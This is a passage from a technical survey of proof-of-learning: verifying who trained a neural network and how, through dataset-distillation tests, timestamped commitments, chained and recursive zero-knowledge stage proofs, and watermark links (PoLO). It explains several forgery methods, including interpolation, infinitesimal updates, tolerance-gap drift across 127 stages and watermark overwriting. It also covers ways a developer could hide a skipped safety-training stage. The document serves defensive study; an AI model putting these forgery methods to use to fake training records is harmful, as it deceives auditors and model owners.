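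Chang and colleagues replace such statistics with a more general criterion. Honest checkpoints depend strongly on the training data, so they should contain information about it. Under their assumptions, the team proves that checkpoints from manipulated algorithms share less information with the data. Measuring this directly is impractical for a large network, so the verifier uses an indirect test:

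1. It picks a fragment of the submitted history and creates a small set of synthetic images. It adjusts the images until training on them from the fragment's first checkpoint ends close to the last one, and repeats this for 300 rounds with different fragments.
2. It trains three new models on the synthetic images alone and measures their average accuracy on real test images.
3. It declares the claimant with the highest accuracy to be the real trainer.

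The prover never has to reveal the training data. The table shows the honest record's accuracy divided by that of the most successful forgery. A ratio below 1 means the verifier would choose a forger.

| Data and network | Smallest synthetic set with a result | Largest synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.60 (10 images) | 1.19 (500 images) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 (10 images) | 1.07 (500 images) |
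| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.94 (100 images) | 1.09 (500 images) |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | 0.94 (100 images) | 1.17 (1,000 images) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.07 (100 images) | 1.30 (1,000 images) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 1.26 (500 images) | 1.41 (1,000 images) |

With the largest sets, the test chose the honest record every time. (For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a second table in the paper implies 1.16 instead of 1.30.) Attack 1 usually came closest to beating the honest record because it resembles honest training. Interpolated checkpoints were much easier to reject, with ratios of up to 10.8. But some margins are narrow for a legal decision, and the verifier has to know that its synthetic set is large enough. The test also only ranks claimants, so it would have no basis for rejecting a forger who was the only claimant.

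A stage proof with a public training program excludes all four attacks, because it fixes the loss function and requires real steps on committed data. Chang and colleagues' test is more useful for logs without proofs. It would not detect a history made with little computation if the steps and data were genuine, because that history would contain the same kind of information as an honest one. Applying the test to large language models would require further work, since most methods for creating the synthetic data are for images and the computation grows with the model's size.

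### Dating the history

If a forged path is valid, its date may be the only thing that distinguishes it from the original. Fang and colleagues therefore emphasise the timestamp that the 2021 scheme already required. A trainer who posts a commitment to the complete history on a public ledger can later show that the history existed by the posting date. This defeats a rival who later copies the history or builds a new path to the published weights.

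If a trainer timestamps a model only once, at the end of training, a thief who copies the model quickly can timestamp it first. Suppose a trainer finishes a model on 1 April and posts the commitment on 5 April, but a thief copies the file on 1 April and posts a commitment on 2 April. The thief's timestamp proves that the thief had the model on 2 April, but not that the thief trained it.

Commitments made during training solve this problem. If the trainer posted a hash of the weights after every epoch from January, most of the record predates the theft. The trainer can open those commitments and prove that the steps between them lead to the disputed model. The thief could not have committed in January to a path towards weights that did not exist until April, except by extraordinary luck. This holds even if someone later discovers a c-cheap algorithm, because the algorithm needs the final weights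 as input.

The protection covers only the part of the history whose commitments were public before the leak. A thief might train a different model honestly, post commitments along the way, then steal the rival's weights and claim that the last few training steps produced them. The verifier should therefore check how far the weights moved after the thief's last commitment before the leak. If the two models were trained independently, that move would have to be comparable to the distance between unrelated models.

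An insider who can read every checkpoint as it appears is harder to stop, because they could post each commitment minutes before the trainer does. The trainer could prevent this by hashing its own public key into the seed for the starting weights and committing to the seed before the first step. Anyone who later proved the same history would have to use a seed that contains the trainer's key. If the seed also includes a public random value, the run can't have begun before that value existed. Together with the posted hashes, this places the training between two known dates.

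The trainer should also commit to the data but need not publish them. Fang and colleagues argue against publication, though the original scheme encouraged it, because it may violate people's privacy and because the attacks of Zhang and colleagues needed the training data to work in their experiments.

Dates are less decisive when the rival presents a modified copy. A thief who trains a new model to imitate the stolen one gets different weights and can produce a genuine, dated history for them. Fang and colleagues note that copying a deep network from its answers alone often takes several orders of magnitude more resources than training it, but a thief with the model file can use more than its answers. They leave open how to measure the resources such imitation requires. The trainer's earlier date shows only that the original model existed first, so the trainer would need other evidence that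 the second model derives from it.

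## Joining stage proofs into a chain

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues propose a *chain of trust* to catch thieves who log only their own fine-tuning of a stolen model. A log that starts from an existing model must come with an earlier published log for that model. If that model was also trained from another one, the verifier needs a third log, and so on back to a random initialization. The verifier keeps a record of the logs it has accepted, so it can look up a base model's log instead of verifying it again.

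Acceptance probabilities multiply along the chain. If the verifier accepts the log of stage j with probability aⱼ, and the checks are independent, it accepts all R logs with probability

a₁ · a₂ · … · a_R.

Suppose the verifier accepts an honest log 99% of the time and rejects the rest because hardware noise exceeds the tolerance. It accepts all ten logs of an honest ten-stage chain with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To reject only 1% of honest chains, it would have to accept each honest log 99.9% of the time, which usually requires a looser tolerance.

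Multiplying the stages' pass probabilities does not make a long chain harder to forge, because a forger still needs only one false stage among nine honest ones. If each honest stage passes with probability 0.99 and the false one passes with probability p, the whole chain passes with probability 0.99⁹ · p, or about 0.91p. The infinitesimal update attack passes a fixed tolerance practically every time, so the verifier would accept the forged chain about 91% of the time, slightly more often than an honest chain (0.99¹⁰, or about 90%).

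Keeping a record of accepted logs means that honest trainers who share a base model don't face the same 1% risk repeatedly. But a forged base-model log that passes once also stays on the record, and every model built on that base model inherits the acceptance.

### Adding up the errors of stage proofs

With stage proofs, the verifier accepts honest stages practically always, so the length of a chain no longer counts against an honest prover. For dishonest provers, suppose the chance of getting a false statement accepted is at most ε for each stage. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Hence

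Pr[the verifier accepts at least one false stage] ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = Rε.

The rule does not require the events to be independent, which matters because one prover may make all the proofs and coordinate them. For ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and R = 10, the bound is 10 · 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. A million stages would raise it only to about 2⁻⁸⁰.

ε has to account for every attempt the prover can make. If each attempt at a favourable Fiat-Shamir challenge succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the prover can make 2⁴⁰ attempts per stage, ε is about 2⁻⁶⁰, and the bound for ten stages rises to about 10⁻¹⁷.

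By the union bound, the individual proofs contribute at most Rε to the chance of a false chain. Commitments link the proofs, because two stages that share a commitment refer to the same model unless the prover breaks the commitment scheme. If the chance of such a break is β, the total chance of a false chain is at most Rε + β.

A chain of stage proofs holds only if the verifier checks every proof against the right circuit and confirms that each stage's output commitment equals the next stage's input commitment. The first checkpoint still needs its own evidence, and the last commitment must open to the model that people use.

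### Valid proofs in a misleading chain

A developer might pre-train a model (C₀ → C₁), teach it to follow instructions (C₁ → C₂) and then train it to refuse dangerous requests (C₂ → C₃). The table lists five ways to mislead a verifier about this history even when each stage passes its own check.

| What the developer does | What the verifier receives | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows the safety stage of another run | C₀ → C₁ → C₂ and D₂ → D₃ | C₂ and D₂ differ |
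| Leaves out the proof of instruction training | C₀ → C₁ and C₂ → C₃ | C₁ and C₂ differ |
| Never does the safety training | C₀ → C₁ → C₂ | A declared list of stages |
| Releases a different branch, B₃ | C₀ → C₁ → C₂ → C₃ | Comparing C₃ with the released model |
| Supports pre-training with a log only | A log for C₀ → C₁, proofs for the rest | A declared method of checking for each stage |

A borrowed stage can also fit the chain exactly. If another company fine-tuned exactly the model in C₂ and the developer adopted the result, that company's proof is a genuine part of the model's history. It misleads only a verifier who wants to know who did the work. For such a verifier, each statement should include an identifier for the run and the prover's public key, so that a proof made for one run fails in another.

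The proof system must then also prevent outsiders from altering someone else's proof to carry a new identifier. The relevant property, simulation extractability, roughly means that seeing other people's proofs does not help a prover who lacks a witness. In *On the Simulation-Extractability of Proof-Carrying Data*, Abdolmaleki, Campanelli and colleagues (2025) study whether recursive proof systems have this property, a question they describe as completely unexplored.

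Comparing commitments can reveal that a proof is missing from the chain, but not that the developer skipped a stage. If the developer never did the safety training, C₀ → C₁ → C₂ is the model's complete and correct history. The verifier can object only if it knows which stages should have happened. The developer should therefore publish a list of stages before training, giving the program, number of steps, data requirements and checking method for each, and marking the last one. Every stage proof then includes a hash of the list and the stage's position in it. The developer may amend the list if plans change, but should publish each amendment before the stage it affects. Checking the proofs against the list shows that each stage took place, though a stage may still have left the model unchanged.

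Branches are harder to rule out because a checkpoint can have any number of successors. If the developer releases B₃ as a file, the verifier can compare it with C₃. If the developer only answers queries over a network, the verifier needs a proof that the answers came from the model in C₃. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a system that produces this kind of proof for every model in an industry benchmark suite for edge devices.

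A developer might also train twenty branches from C₂, test them all and show only the best. Every commitment in that branch's chain would match, and the released model would be the one the chain produced. But a verifier who assumes the test score came from a single attempt will overrate the model. A public register would reveal the other nineteen branches if developers had to enter each stage before starting it. Developers could still experiment in private and register only a repeat of the best recipe. If the data order comes from a public random value published after registration, the repeat will at least differ from the private run, and its score may be lower.

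A stage that the verifier checks only by recomputation limits the security of the whole chain. With nine stage proofs and one training log that a forger can get accepted with probability p, the bound on the forger's chance of success is 9ε + p, which is practically p. The weak stage will often be pre-training, since proving it takes by far the most computation. The verifier should therefore report how it checked each stage along with its verdict on the chain. If an auditor repeats the weak stage bit for bit, a forger has no tolerance to exploit, but everyone else has to trust the auditor.

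### When neighbouring models only have to be close

A designer may want to relax the equality between stages if, for example, one company trains in 16-bit floating point and the next proves its fine-tuning in fixed-point arithmetic. If the verifier allows a gap of up to γ between the output of one stage and the input of the next, the gaps across the R − 1 joints in a chain of R stages can add up to (R − 1)γ.

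With γ = 0.57, the fixed tolerance from the example of the infinitesimal update attack, a chain of ten stages can have nine gaps of up to 0.57 each. A forger can point all nine in the same direction, moving the model by up to about 5.1, or 7% of the distance between two independently trained ResNet-20 models. Honest rounding errors mostly point in unrelated directions, so nine gaps of that size would typically move the model by only about 1.7.

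Without a limit on the number of stages, the forger can cover the full distance of 71.5. This takes 127 stages, with 126 joints between them. Each stage is one training step with a learning rate of zero, so its output equals its input and its proof is valid. At each joint, the forger moves the weights by less than 0.57 towards the stolen model. This is interpolation again, but with the false moves between proofs instead of between the checkpoints of a log. At the 15 minutes per step that Abbaszadeh and colleagues measured for a larger network, all the proofs would take about 32 hours.

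A limit on the sum of all the gaps would stop this attack, but the prover could still concentrate the whole allowed gap on the few weights that matter most. It is safer to require exact equality and make each conversion its own stage. A public rounding rule allows only one result, so the prover has nothing to choose. With 16 binary digits after the point, rounding to the nearest value moves each weight by at most 2⁻¹⁷ and the vector of all 270,000 ResNet-20 weights by at most 0.004. The proof needs only a quotient-and-remainder check for each weight, much like the rows of the one-weight example.

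### Separate proofs or one merged proof

A verifier who checks the stage proofs separately can see where a chain fails. Different companies can use different proof systems, and a flaw in one system affects only the stages that rely on it. But the verifier learns how many stages there were, and the total size of the proofs grows with each stage.

The alternative is to use recursion across the whole chain, as some systems already do within a stage. *Zecale* (2020) traces the idea to Valiant, who in 2008 studied proofs that certify the checking of earlier proofs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues later built the first practical version for one common family of proofs, using pairs of elliptic curves with compatible number systems so that a proof on one curve can efficiently check a proof on the other.

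*Proof-carrying data* generalises this to work that passes between many parties. Chiesa's master's thesis, *Proof-Carrying Data* (2010), set out the idea. Each party receives messages with proofs attached, does some work with private data, and sends on a new message with a new proof. The proof shows that the outgoing message complies with a fixed rule, the *compliance predicate* (*SNARKs to the rescue*, 2020).

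For a chain of training stages, the message after stage i could be

zᵢ = (C₀, Cᵢ, i, L),

where L is the hash of the declared list. The weights, data and training randomness stay private. The predicate would accept zᵢ if

1. the incoming message zᵢ₋₁ has the same C₀ and L, and its position is i − 1;
2. the training program and the data match entry i of the list;
3. running that program on the weights in Cᵢ₋₁ produces the weights in Cᵢ.

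The new proof also covers the check of the previous one, so the final verifier needs only z_R and a single proof. However, the verifier no longer sees the intermediate commitments and has to rely on the predicate for every comparison in the table above. If the designer left out the position and the list, the final proof would show only that some sequence of valid stages led from C₀ to C_R, and the verifier could not detect a skipped safety stage.

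Proof-carrying data also handles histories that a simple chain cannot. *Breaking the O(√n)-Bit Barrier* (2020) formally defines the work as a graph in which the predicate checks each output against the messages from all its parents. A developer who averages the weights of two models could therefore attach both models' histories to the result.

Checking a complete proof inside every new proof takes a lot of computation. Accumulation schemes reduce it by folding many claims into one and leaving the main check until the end. To fold the claims a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂, for example, the verifier picks a random number r, and the prover shows that

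a₁ + r·a₂ = b₁ + r·b₂.

If either original claim is false, at most one value of r makes the combined claim true. Real proofs also contain products, and the prover has to add correction terms for these.

Chen and colleagues started from a scheme that folds each new proof into a running total, so the folds have to happen one after another. They changed it so that any two totals can be folded together, which means twelve proofs need four rounds of parallel folding instead of eleven folds in a row. In their tests on inference, this made proving up to six times faster. Folding shows that all the proofs are valid but not that they belong together. ZKTorch connects the parts of a network by using each part's output commitment as the next part's input, and folded training stages would need to be linked in the same way.

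### Why depth weakens the security argument

The depth of a recursive proof is the number of layers in the longest path from the first message to the last. Security arguments get weaker as depth increases because of how cryptographers prove knowledge soundness.

With separate proofs, the argument requires running an extractor on the cheating prover once for each proof. Suppose extraction takes 100 times as long as the prover's own program. Ten stages then take 1,000 times as long. In a recursive chain, the first extraction yields only the witness for the last stage, which includes the proof for the stage before. Going back another stage requires treating the prover and the extractor together as a new prover and running another extractor on it. Each stage multiplies the time by 100, so ten stages take 10²⁰ times as long.

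The argument ends in a contradiction because a successful forger, combined with the extractors, would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. There is no contradiction if the extractors need an infeasible amount of time. *IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model* (2025) identifies rapid growth in extraction time as one limit on the provable security of recursive proofs.

The hash function causes a separate problem, because Valiant's security proof treats it as a random oracle in some places and as a short circuit in others. Valiant acknowledged that this was non-standard and conjectured that the standard method would not be enough. Fourteen years later, Hall-Andersen and Nielsen proved the conjecture under mild extra assumptions. Designers of recursive proofs therefore have to accept either a heuristic step or a further assumption.

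None of this amounts to an attack. Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi (2025), in *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?*, report that most existing schemes have security proofs only for constant depth, meaning a number of layers that stays the same as the designer raises the security level. It remains unclear whether these schemes become insecure at greater depths or whether the proof techniques are too weak. The team established three results:

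- **A weak guarantee at great depth implies a strong one at smaller depth.** If a scheme is sound at depth D for infinitely many security levels, though perhaps not for all of them, it is sound in the ordinary sense at some smaller depth.
- **Security does not fade gradually.** One might hope that a scheme whose error stops being negligible beyond constant depth would keep at least some weaker guarantee a little further on. The team shows that it does not in general.
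- **Depth can be boosted.** From a scheme that is secure at depth d, a designer can build one that is secure at depth d^ρ, as long as this grows no faster than a polynomial. With d = 10 and ρ = 3, for example, that would be 1,000 layers.

These results describe what happens as the security level grows, so a designer cannot use them to calculate how many bits of security a particular system keeps after ten layers. Still, a chain of ten or twelve stages has a small, fixed depth, which existing security proofs cover best. Recursion over every training step of a long stage goes far deeper, to 78,000 layers for the 2021 experiments, and checking the stage proofs separately does not reduce that depth.

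A declared list of stages helps here as well, because it fixes the depth of the chain. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* presents folding schemes that are sound only for a limited number of consecutive steps, and shows that these are enough for proof-carrying data whose depth is fixed beforehand. The result is still heuristic once a real hash function replaces the random oracle. For a dozen stages, checking each stage's proof separately seems the better default. Merging the proofs makes sense when the prover has to hide the number of stages or the proof must stay small.

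### Watermarks as links

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLO*, link the parts of a training run without cryptographic proofs of the steps and without recomputation. They use watermarks, which are strings of bits hidden in a model's weights that anyone with the right key can read. The trainer divides the run into shards and does the following for each shard x:

1. The trainer computes a hash of the previous checkpoint Wₓ₋₁, the shard number, a secret value from the verifier and the trainer's identity.
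2. This hash determines the next watermark, the key for reading it and the weights that will hold it.
3. The trainer continues training with an extra loss term that pushes the watermark into those weights, followed by a direct adjustment, until at least 99% of the bits read correctly.
4. The trainer adds random noise to some of the other weights to protect the training data, and saves the result as Wₓ.

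To check a shard, the verifier tests the accuracy of Wₓ, works out the expected watermark from Wₓ₋₁ and accepts if at least 70% of the bits match. Random bits match about half the time, so with 512 or more bits the chance of reaching 70% is negligible. The verifier never sees the training data. Deng and colleagues claim that verification takes 1.5% to 10% of the work of traditional methods. In their timings, it took between 1.4% and 20% as long as training with watermarks. The highest share was for a short watermark on a small network.

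The hash fixes the order of the shards, because changing one checkpoint changes the watermark that the next one must contain. It also ties each shard to an owner. A company that sells a model can add a short fine-tuning shard with the buyer's identity and keep the earlier history. However, the verifier checks only that Wₓ performs well and contains the right watermark, not that training led from Wₓ₋₁ to Wₓ.

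Deng and colleagues report that forging such a record takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of honest generation, and elsewhere mention a factor of about 5. They tested two families of attack. In the first, the forger fine-tunes every checkpoint to replace the owner's watermark, which took 1.03 to 4.5 times as long as the honest run. In the second, the forger overwrites selected weights directly, which took only 1% to 6% as long but damaged the model. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80% in the mildest case and from 73% to 31% in one of the worst.

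The fine-tuning attack mostly preserved accuracy and typically gave the forger a watermark with over 95% of its bits correct, so the forged record could pass both tests. Deng and colleagues count the attack as a failure because it takes more work than honest training and the owner's watermark stays detectable. But in 4 of the 24 configurations, the match with the owner's watermark fell below 70%, so a verifier using their threshold would have found only the forger's. Those forgeries took 1.7 to 2.7 times the work of honest training. A lower threshold would help, since even the weakest match with the owner's watermark, 64% of 512 bits, is about six standard deviations above chance.

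Deng and colleagues' goal for PoLO is *economic* unforgeability, which means that forging a shard costs at least as much as training it honestly. Doubling an attacker's budget may therefore be enough to forge a shard in PoLO, whereas under a soundness guarantee the chance of forgery would remain negligible. Economic unforgeability may be acceptable in a marketplace where forgers want a profit and the operator rejects models without a valid watermark, which is the only setting PoLO is meant for. It gives little protection against a developer who would pay extra to hide a stolen base model.

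The formal definition also has a gap. The attacker receives all the genuine checkpoints and succeeds by producing an accepted pair that differs from the original one. An attacker could do this with almost no work by taking a genuine pair and slightly changing one weight that holds no part of the watermark. The definition should at least require the forged pair to carry a different identity. Even then, the security of the hash function doesn't establish how much work it takes to embed a watermark, so the claimed difficulty of forgery depends on the two families of attack that the team tried. Stage proofs can establish the same ordering without changing the model by including the previous commitment, the stage's position and the prover's identity in each statement.
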